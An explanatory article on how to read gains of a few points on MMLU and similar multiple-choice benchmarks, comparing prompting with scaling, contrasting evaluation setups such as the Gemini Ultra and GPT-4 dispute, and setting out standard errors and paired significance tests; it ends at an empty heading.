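# What a few percentage points mean on MMLU and other multiple-choice benchmarks: gains from structured prompting compared with gains from scaling

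## What a multiple-choice score is, and two ways to raise it

Multiple-choice benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions that researchers use to measure and compare language models. Each question has a fixed list of options, one of which the benchmark's makers have marked as correct. A model's score is its accuracy, the share of questions on which it picks the marked option. The best known benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), released in 2020. Papers and product announcements often report gains of a few percentage points on it. For example, a research group might report that a better prompt (the text given to the model) added three points, or a company might report that its new model beats the old one by two.

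How much a three-point gain matters depends partly on the number of questions in the test, since three points can be more than four hundred questions on one test and six on another. It also depends on how the gain was made, because changing the prompt and using a bigger model raise a score in very different ways.

### The benchmarks

The original MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Scores are based on the test set, which has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject. Each question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. Crowd workers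 without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the results of top human test-takers where available and educated guesses otherwise.

Because models can guess, differences in score are smaller than differences in how many answers they know. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 44% corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers, and a three-point gain in score corresponds to a four-point gain in *k*. Real models can often rule out an option or two, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

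The difference between two accuracies is measured in percentage points, but many papers print it with a per cent sign. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with several kinds of prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.8%, which the paper prints as "+5.0%". This is a gain of 5 percentage points, which is a 7.7% relative increase in accuracy and a 14% relative reduction in the error rate.

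By 2024 the leading models were getting similar scores on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small open models on MMLU and discarded the 5,886 of its 13,937 questions that more than four of the models got right. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and two academic datasets. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, and experts then removed faulty questions. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. The questions have 9.47 options on average, with 83% having ten and the rest fewer. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro.

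GPQA Diamond is far smaller, with 198 graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry, each with four options. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the highest-quality part of a larger set called GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from an independent testing company, reports that PhD-level experts score 65%, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 81.2% for expert validators. A claim that a model has passed "expert level" on GPQA Diamond may therefore refer to either score, and the two are about 16 points apart.

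| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Score by guessing | Questions in three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 4 | 25% | about 420 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to 10 | about 11% | about 360 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | 6 |

### The top MMLU scores since 2020

In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 43.9% on MMLU. Three smaller versions, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3 is the usual starting point for the series, but UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained further on other question-answering data, scored higher at the time, reaching 48.9%.

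GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and Wang and colleagues found that most leading models of early and mid-2024 still scored between 86% and 87%. OpenAI published later results in *simple evals*, a public library of test code that it stopped updating for new models in July 2025. It lists the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 88.7%, o1 at 91.8% and o3, on its highest setting, at 93.3%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) dates the o1 result to December 2024 and notes that it exceeded the 89.8% estimate for experts. In October 2026, *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported single-run scores for six recent models, ranging from 87.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

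These figures come from different prompts and different testers, so a difference of a point or so between neighbouring scores may mean nothing, but the overall trend is clear enough. Scores rose 42.5 points in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or about three points every two months. They rose 8 points in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and the best score of October 2026. A prompt that really added three points at the top of the range would match more than a third of that 8-point gain.

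Developers of the strongest models have largely stopped publishing MMLU results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for any frontier model in its survey. This is a sign that MMLU is saturated, meaning that it no longer reliably separates the best models. Harder tests are also becoming saturated. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.8% on MMLU-Pro in the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra leads GPQA Diamond with 96.3%, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both benchmarks as "legacy evaluations".

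Google's well-known MMLU score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra does not fit the series. Google compared it with GPT-4's 86.4% but used a special prompting method only for its own model, as Mai and Liang point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, a write-up of a Stanford project that tests many models with the same prompts. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

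### How an answer becomes a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The original MMLU test used these probabilities to score models without having them write an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt with a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, and the question to be answered, ending with "Answer:". They then compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's choice. If a model gives A 20%, B 45%, C 25% and D 5%, its answer is B.

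This method always produces an answer and needs very little computing. However, it leaves the model no room to work through the question, because all the computation must happen before the first token. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Mai and Liang write that their project dropped the method because the interfaces for Claude 3 and other models did not expose these probabilities.

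The alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program find the letter in it. Mai and Liang use the simplest version of this, with a prompt designed to elicit only a letter. Claude 3 still replied in full sentences until they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

In the longer form, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Wang and colleagues score MMLU-Pro this way. Their program searches the reply for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", tries a looser pattern if it finds nothing, and picks an option at random if both fail. Some errors therefore have little to do with the subject matter. Expert annotators reviewed 120 questions that GPT-4o got wrong and found that the model had made no selection in 5% of them and the program had misread the reply in 1%.

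OpenAI's *simple evals* also has the model write out its reasoning before answering, with a short instruction and no solved examples. Its maintainers argue that this better reflects how people use the models. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, having GPT-4o write out its reasoning instead of answering directly changed its score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. An MMLU-Pro score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

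### Structured prompting

Structured prompting means raising a fixed model's score by changing how one asks. The model's parameters stay as they were. Its main forms are these:

- Worked examples: the tester places a few solved questions ahead of the real one, a practice also known as few-shot prompting.
- Chain-of-thought: the tester requests that the model write out its reasoning before it answers.
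- Optimised instructions: a program tries out many wordings and sets of examples on spare questions and keeps the combination that scores best.
- Voting: the tester collects several answers to the same question and takes the most common one.

The first of these is as old as MMLU itself. GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without solved examples and 43.9% with them.

Optimisation is the least familiar form, and Aali and colleagues describe two versions of it. The simpler one runs the model on a set of training questions and keeps the correct replies as candidate examples. It then tests random sets of up to three examples on separate validation questions and returns the set that scores best. In the more elaborate version, a second language model also drafts new instructions, and a statistical search looks for the best pairing of instruction and examples. Neither version uses the questions that count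 towards the final score, because the search could then find a prompt that just happens to suit those questions.

Voting helps because a model that samples its words with some randomness will reach the right answer on some attempts and miss it on others. But the majority answer can be wrong even when some attempts are right. Kaliaperumal had a small open model attempt 100 school mathematics problems four times each. At least one attempt was right on 79 problems, but the majority answer was right on only 62.

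All four are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can already do. A prompt may supply a format, more room to reason or a second attempt. More room to reason will rarely help if the model doesn't know which nerve or statute a question refers to.

### Scaling and reasoning models

Scaling means raising scores by training with more compute, data and parameters. For example, when Mai and Liang tested Meta's open Llama 2 models on MMLU with the same prompts throughout, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 45.8%, the one with 13 billion 55.4% and the one with 70 billion 69.5%. Most comparisons between an old model and a new one don't isolate the effect of scale, because the new model usually also has better training data and a different training recipe. UnifiedQA's lead over a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size shows how much the recipe can matter.

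Until 2024, the two routes were fairly easy to tell apart, because prompting happened after training and scaling happened during it. Reasoning models have made the distinction less clear. They are trained to reason before answering, so testers no longer need to request it with a chain-of-thought prompt, and they reason at far greater length than prompted models did. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Stanford HAI describes R1's training as a form of reinforcement learning that compares groups of the model's own outputs against preset rules. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* allowed its models up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, for each question in its evaluation.

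Such models therefore have less to gain from prompts. In the experiments by Aali and colleagues, the best structured prompt raised the score of the reasoning model o3-mini by 2.3 points on average, compared with 4.8 to 12.6 points for the five other models. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini scored 76.2% when asked to reason step by step, slightly below the 77.1% it scored without that request.

When a reasoning model beats an older one by three points, part of the lead may be a gain that once came from prompting and now comes from training. A fair comparison lets the older model reason too. OpenAI's table does this. GPT-4o scored 88.7% when prompted to write out its reasoning, so o1's 3.1-point lead is in addition to any gain from that prompt.

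Some gains can't be classed as purely prompting or scaling. OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning o3-mini does. In *simple evals*, switching from the low setting to the high one raised its MMLU score from 84.9% to 86.9% and its GPQA score from 67.6% to 77.2%. Nobody retrained the model between those runs, so in that respect the gain is like one from structured prompting. But the setting works only because OpenAI had already trained the model to make use of the extra reasoning, and Kaliaperumal accordingly treats computing used while answering as a new target of scaling.

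## Check that the two scores were obtained in the same way

A gap of a few points between two models can come entirely from how each was tested. In December 2023, Google and Microsoft published record MMLU scores for two different models about a week apart. Each company used its own elaborate prompt, and which model scored higher depended on the prompt.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, the company's largest model at the time, and cites 86.4% as the previous best. OpenAI had reported the 86.4% for GPT-4, which saw five worked examples and then answered each question directly.

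Gemini Ultra had 32 attempts at each question and wrote out its reasoning every time. If enough of the attempts agreed, Google took the majority answer. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave without any written reasoning. For example, if the required share were 60% and 25 of the 32 attempts ended in B, the answer would be B, but if the most popular option had only 12 votes, the direct answer would count instead. Google set the required share for each model using validation questions kept apart from the test.

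Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 with five worked examples and a direct answer. Google also ran its own tests of GPT-4 through OpenAI's public API, so the two models can be compared in several ways.

| How the models answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, direct answer (each developer's figure) | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Direct answer (Google's runs) | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
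| Majority of 32 attempts (Google's runs) | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Majority of 32 attempts, or the direct answer if they disagree (Google's runs) | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |
| Each company's best prompt | 90.04% | 90.10% | GPT-4 by 0.06 |

Gemini Ultra leads in only one row, the one that uses Google's new method on both models. When a model's attempts disagree, this method falls back on its direct answer, which added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's. Google's rationale was that written reasoning can hurt accuracy on these questions, but it is unclear why this should matter so much more for one model. The 3.6-point lead that Google advertised appears in no row because it compares Gemini Ultra's score using its best prompt with GPT-4's score using a plain one.

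The last row comes from *Steering at the Frontier*, Microsoft's reply. It uses Medprompt, a prompting method that Microsoft's researchers had developed for medical exams, which combines selected worked examples, written reasoning and voting. Medprompt scored 89.1% on MMLU with five calls to GPT-4 per question and 89.56% with 20 calls. An extended version with up to 31 calls scored 90.10%. *promptbase*, Microsoft's public collection of prompting scripts, describes the extra calls. Ten are prompts for a direct answer, and one has GPT-4 judge whether the question needs a scratch pad. Depending on that judgment, the votes from written reasoning count double or half.

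Microsoft's winning margin of 0.06 points is about eight questions out of 14,079, and it does not show how Gemini Ultra would have done with the same prompt. As Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* pointed out that month, Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra, so it could not have run the comparison. Outsiders could not repeat Microsoft's result either, because the extended method needed token probabilities that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide.

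The table also has two scores for GPT-4 answering directly, 86.4% and 84.2%. Google's method therefore improved GPT-4 by either 0.9 or 3.1 points, depending on which score is the baseline.

### One test for every model

Disputes of this kind led Mai and Liang to publish standardised MMLU scores in 2024, as part of Stanford's HELM project. Besides Google's comparison, they cited several other problems. Outside testers sometimes got much lower scores than developers. One group measured 65.22% for Gemini Pro with five examples, where Google had reported 71.8%. Many developers did not publish their exact prompts, and most did not say that they had used open-source test code. The published scores for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 came from internal versions of the models that nobody else could test.

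HELM gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, used all 57 subjects and all the test questions, and published every prompt and reply. Small exceptions were unavoidable. For example, Anthropic's interface rejected any Claude 2 prompt that did not follow the company's dialogue format.

Mai and Liang list the developer's score and the HELM score for 25 models. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 5.0 points and averaged 3.1. GPT-4, for example, scored 82.4% on HELM, while its developer reported 86.4%. Of the 17 models with downloadable parameters, 16 scored within 1.8 points of the developer's figure, and most scored slightly higher on HELM. The exception was Mistral 7B, which scored 3.5 points lower on HELM.

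Written reasoning probably explains part of the drop for the closed models. Google's report lists Claude 2's 78.5% as a chain-of-thought result. HELM lists that same figure as the developer's score for Claude 2.1, which scored 73.5% when it had to answer with only a letter.

These shifts are large enough to change how models rank. PaLM 2 was 1.7 points ahead of Llama 3 70B in the developers' own figures but 0.7 points behind it on HELM.

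Even a standard test involves choices that can change the score a lot. A year earlier, the public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had shown a far lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA than Meta's own paper did. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares eight models on three versions of the MMLU test: the original code, HELM's code and the Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source library that the leaderboard relied on. All three versions used the same questions and supplied five worked examples. Five of the eight models show the pattern.

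| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Question:" came before the question. The code differed mainly in how it turned a model's output into an answer. The original code considered only the letters A to D. HELM's code required the correct letter to be the model's most probable next token overall, so a model that ranked an unrelated word higher got no credit. The Harness compared the probabilities of each option's letter and text together, so the option's wording and length could affect the result.

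LLaMA 65B scored 14.8 points lower on the Harness than with the original code and fell from first place to second, behind Falcon 40B. Falcon 7B, which scored at chance level with the original code, gained almost ten points. Contributors then rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to follow the original method, and Hugging Face began to rerun its leaderboard. No version is obviously right. Hugging Face noted that comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much, because it hides cases in which they would not have produced a letter.

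Reported scores on newer benchmarks seem to be more consistent. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models released up to 2025. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. However, the developer's score was higher for six of the eight models, and a comparison of this size would miss any gap smaller than about four to six points. Some gaps are also larger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because developers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are.

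### When the baseline already contains reasoning

The problem that arises when comparing two models can also arise with a single model, when a researcher measures how much a better prompt adds. The gain from chain-of-thought is the accuracy with written reasoning minus the accuracy with direct answers, and the direct-answer accuracy is harder to determine than it seems.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. If the model does, the baseline already includes part of the gain.

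Ariel and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves, up to the point where the result should go, and let the model add at most 16 tokens. In one of their examples, a model has to divide 10 by 2/3. The chain-of-thought reply is correct and takes 218 tokens. The requested reply takes 84 tokens because the model explains how to divide by a fraction, although it was instructed not to. The forced reply takes 12 tokens and is marked wrong because it contains an unfinished multiplication.

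The study tested 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters each. Its three main benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). It ran each model with 24 variants of the prompt.

The study did not include MMLU. On GSM8K and MATH-500 a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list, so those results apply to multiple-choice benchmarks only by analogy. BIG-Bench Hard is the closest to MMLU, since many of its tasks have lettered options.

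The models often wrote more than a bare answer when asked for one. On average, 43% of their answers to such requests on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. In a separate test on the two mathematics benchmarks, a third of the answers were still long though the prompt told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances".

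Length is an imperfect sign of reasoning, so Ariel and colleagues used a language model to look for reasoning steps in 2,525 of the answers and checked its judgements against those of two human raters. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, the long answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced to answer directly and 46.9% right with chain-of-thought.

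Long answers in the requested baseline can shrink the measured gain from chain-of-thought. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* its accuracy when forced to answer directly, and *w* the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the requested baseline is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and the gain measured against it is (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*). For example, if half of the requested answers are long, the measured gain is half of *C* − *F*.

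The clearest case was Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode switched off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models they tested on both mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought improved its score by 2.7 points against the requested baseline and by 16.0 points against the forced one. Qwen4-Max had given long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. On BIG-Bench Hard the two gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points.

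Unprompted reasoning in the baseline can reorder models' gains from chain-of-thought as well as shrink them, because some models do it far more than others. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more under each of two baselines. The answer changed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching to another variant of the prompt while keeping the same baseline changed the order of only 4% to 8% of pairs. Many of the reversals between baselines involved models with similar gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than five points apart under both baselines also changed order.

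The choice of baseline also affects claims about scale. Earlier papers reported that larger models benefit more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight model series, each made up of different-sized models from one developer. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series against the requested baseline and in four against the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six against the requested baseline and in all eight against the forced one.

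Neither baseline suits every purpose. Requested answers are the better baseline for someone who will use a model by asking it for short answers. Forcing an answer removes the written reasoning, but it can also affect the model in other ways. One Qwen model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for a bare answer and 50.7% when the testers began the answer for it, even though it hardly ever wrote out its working. The formula failed on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, where answers are often long names and chain-of-thought adds a median of only 0.7 points. Switching baselines still reversed the order of 21% of the pairs there, because the differences between models were so small.

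MMLU may resemble HotpotQA in this respect, because reasoning adds little to strong models' scores on it. The measured gain for GPT-4o was 1.5 points, so a baseline in which the model sometimes reasons can't hide much. But when gains are this small, a small shift in the baseline could reverse their ranking. The distortion can be much larger on MMLU-Pro. Suppose that reasoning adds 19 points to a model's score when the tester forces direct answers in the baseline. If the tester only requests direct answers and the model reasons anyway on 40% of the questions, the measured gain will be about 11 points.

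The original MMLU scoring method is in effect a forced baseline, since the model never writes anything. HELM's method is closer to a requested baseline, since it asks the model for a single letter. There are fewer baselines to choose from for the newest models, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### A checklist

Before reading anything into a gap of a few points, one should find out the following about both scores.

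- Model version: names such as "GPT-4" cover several models. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, noted in 2024 that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's scores for the original GPT-4, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo was already available. On HumanEval, a coding test, Opus led by 84.9% to 67%. Microsoft had by then reported 87.8% for GPT-4 on the same test. Chan read Microsoft's code and found that this higher score came from using GPT-4 Turbo and owed nothing to clever prompting.
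- Worked examples: the number matters, and so does whether they show reasoning or only answers. In the study by Ariel and colleagues, five examples with bare answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points measured within the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 within the forced one. The examples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked.
- Reasoning on or off: OpenAI announced GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7%, which is 1.9 points above Claude 3 Opus. But only GPT-4o had used chain-of-thought. Without it GPT-4o scored 87.2%, and the lead shrinks to 0.4 points.
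- Calls per question: averaging the scores of 16 separate runs makes a result steadier but does not tend to raise it. Taking a vote over 16 answers to each question can raise it. A phrase such as "16 runs" could describe either, and the label on Google's score, "CoT@32", refers to 32 sampled answers and not to 32 worked examples, as Interconnects took it to mean.
- Answer extraction: a tester has to decide what to do with replies that contain no usable answer. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut replies short, and Epoch AI counted the failed requests as wrong answers. The models' scores on GPQA Diamond fell accordingly.
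- Question subset: an "MMLU" score may not cover all of MMLU. A smaller leaderboard from the HELM project, HELM Lite, uses only five of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Its scores often differ from those on the full test.
- Cost: Microsoft's 31 calls per question would add up to about 436,000 calls over the whole test set, against 14,079 for one direct answer to each question. Someone willing to pay for that many calls might instead run a larger model once per question, in which case the larger model's score is the more useful baseline.

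## Test the difference against sampling error

Two systems' scores can differ by chance even when the systems are tested identically, because a benchmark contains one particular set of questions, and another set of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. Few researchers report how large this effect is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics. Readers can often make a rough estimate themselves from the two scores and the number of questions.

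### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. The students who gathered MMLU's questions could have taken different questions on the same subjects from other sources. An MMLU score is an estimate of the share of the whole pool that the model would get right, which is what most people who look at the score want to know.

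The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the accuracy on the whole pool, so a model that would get 90% of the pool right will usually score between 88.1% and 91.9% on a 1,000-question test.

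The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. It is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 1.6 points on 1,000 questions, and shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%.

The standard error formula simplifies by treating MMLU's questions as a random sample from a larger pool, which they are not. It also accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the answer key, leaked questions or a prompt that happens to suit one model, all of which can shift a score.

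### The error in a difference

In an unpaired comparison, the two systems answer different questions, so the sampling errors in their scores are independent and the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When the two standard errors are about equal, this is about 1.41 times either one.

If both systems answered the same questions, they share some of their luck, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. A paired comparison takes this into account. Its standard error is

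√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results, question by question. It is 1 if they get exactly the same questions right and 0 if one system's success gives no hint of the other's. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal errors, the paired error is the same as the error of one score.

Real models come close to this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of a single model's score. (This is Sida Wang of Meta, not the Wang of MMLU-Pro.) Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two LLMs of similar ability have the same chance of answering any given question correctly, and this chance is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. About half of the variance in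 a score then comes from the difficulty of the questions. Both LLMs share that half, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The other half comes from each LLM's own luck, and the two LLMs' halves add up to the variance of one score.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, close to the factor of 2 that Wang's rule implies.

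The table shows the results of both formulas for two systems that score about 90%. A difference counts as significant here if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a difference that large no more than 5% of the time.

| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant difference, unpaired | Smallest significant difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
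| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.25 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.27 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| A 1,000-question sample | 1,000 | 0.95 points | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points | 4.2 points |
| One MMLU subject | 100 | 3.0 points | 8.3 points | 5.9 points |

A three-point gain is therefore about six times the smallest significant difference on the full MMLU, but on GPQA Diamond it could easily be due to chance. On MMLU, GPT-4o's 0.4-point lead over Claude 3 Opus without chain-of-thought is not significant, and neither is Microsoft's 0.06-point lead over Gemini Ultra.

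Passing this test rules out only sampling error. When both models were given five worked examples, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points, about six times the unpaired standard error. Sampling error can hardly explain a lead that large, but the lead reversed when Google changed the prompt.

Wang's rule fails for models that score close to chance. On MMLU, the standard error of the difference between two such models is closer to the unpaired figure, because the models don't share lucky guesses. The rule can still be fairly close for weak models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models that scored between 24% and 29% on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The standard error was about 1.15 points for one score and 1.28 points for a paired difference.

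### Counting wins and losses

Anyone who has the results question by question can calculate the paired error instead of relying on the rule. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which system is better. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the first system gets right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the difference *c* − *b* has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses

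*z* = (*c* − *b*)/√(*b* + *c*).

The difference is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose two prompts score 90% and 92% on the same 1,000 questions. The second prompt gets 20 more right, but whether that lead is statistically significant depends on how many questions only one of the two prompts answers correctly.

| Only the first prompt right | Only the second prompt right | Disagreements | *z* |
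|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 2.2 |
| 75 | 95 | 170 | 1.5 |

The gain is significant in the first case but not in the second. Two unrelated systems with these scores would disagree on about 164 questions, so we would expect the second case if the two prompts had almost nothing in common. Wang's rule corresponds to about 90 disagreements and a *z* of 2.1. In principle the number could be anywhere from 20 to 180, which would put *z* anywhere from 4.5 down to 1.5, so we cannot tell from the two scores alone whether this gain is significant.

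Two prompts for the same model often disagree on fewer questions than two different models do, and Wang expects paired tests to be especially sensitive in such controlled experiments. A researcher who tests a prompt and publishes only the two accuracies leaves out the paired results, which would best support a small gain.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang splits the chance error in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Prediction noise arises because the model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The two variances add up to the total variance, so the standard errors in the table above cover both when the model answers each question once.

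Data noise exists even if a model always gives the same answers. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. With another 100 questions from the same pool, A's score would typically change by about five, so B's lead of two is weak evidence that B is better.

Averaging several runs of the test reduces only the prediction variance. If a model answers each question *K* times, the prediction variance falls to 1/*K* of its original size and the data variance stays the same, so the benefit depends on which is larger. Miller worked out a case in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Two answers per question cut the variance of a single score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

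In a paired comparison, averaging can help more, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of what remained. On MATH-500, the data part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the size of the prediction part. Wang also gives an example with HumanEval, the 164-question coding test, for two models that score about 50%:

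| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging could make a similar difference on GPQA Diamond. Suppose the prediction part of the paired error is twice the data part, so its variance is four times as large. If each model takes the test 16 times, as in Epoch AI's runs, the total variance falls from 5 units to 1.25 and the standard error halves. The smallest significant difference at 90% accuracy then falls from 4.2 points to 2.1. Even an unlimited number of runs would only lower it to 1.9.

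The spread between repeated runs is only part of the error. It leaves out data noise because every run uses the same questions. A developer who reports "±0.3 over five runs" on a 198-question test has omitted a part of the error that may be several times larger. It is also a mistake to treat each answer as if it came from a separate question. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 answers but cover only 198 questions.

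A third mistake is to lower the temperature so that the model's answers vary less. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and may turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging repeated answers can't remove. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at the normal temperature, it will always answer correctly at temperature zero, and if it has a 40% chance, it will always answer wrongly. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the variance between questions. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise was larger at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but their total was about the same. As at temperature zero, the original MMLU method has no prediction noise but plenty of data noise, because it takes the most probable letter.

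Wang concludes that a gain in average accuracy can be real and still disappear when users combine several answers by majority vote. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, the one-point difference in average accuracy becomes highly significant. But if each model's final answer is the majority of many answers, both models will score close to 100%.

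### Accuracy on the benchmark and on questions like it

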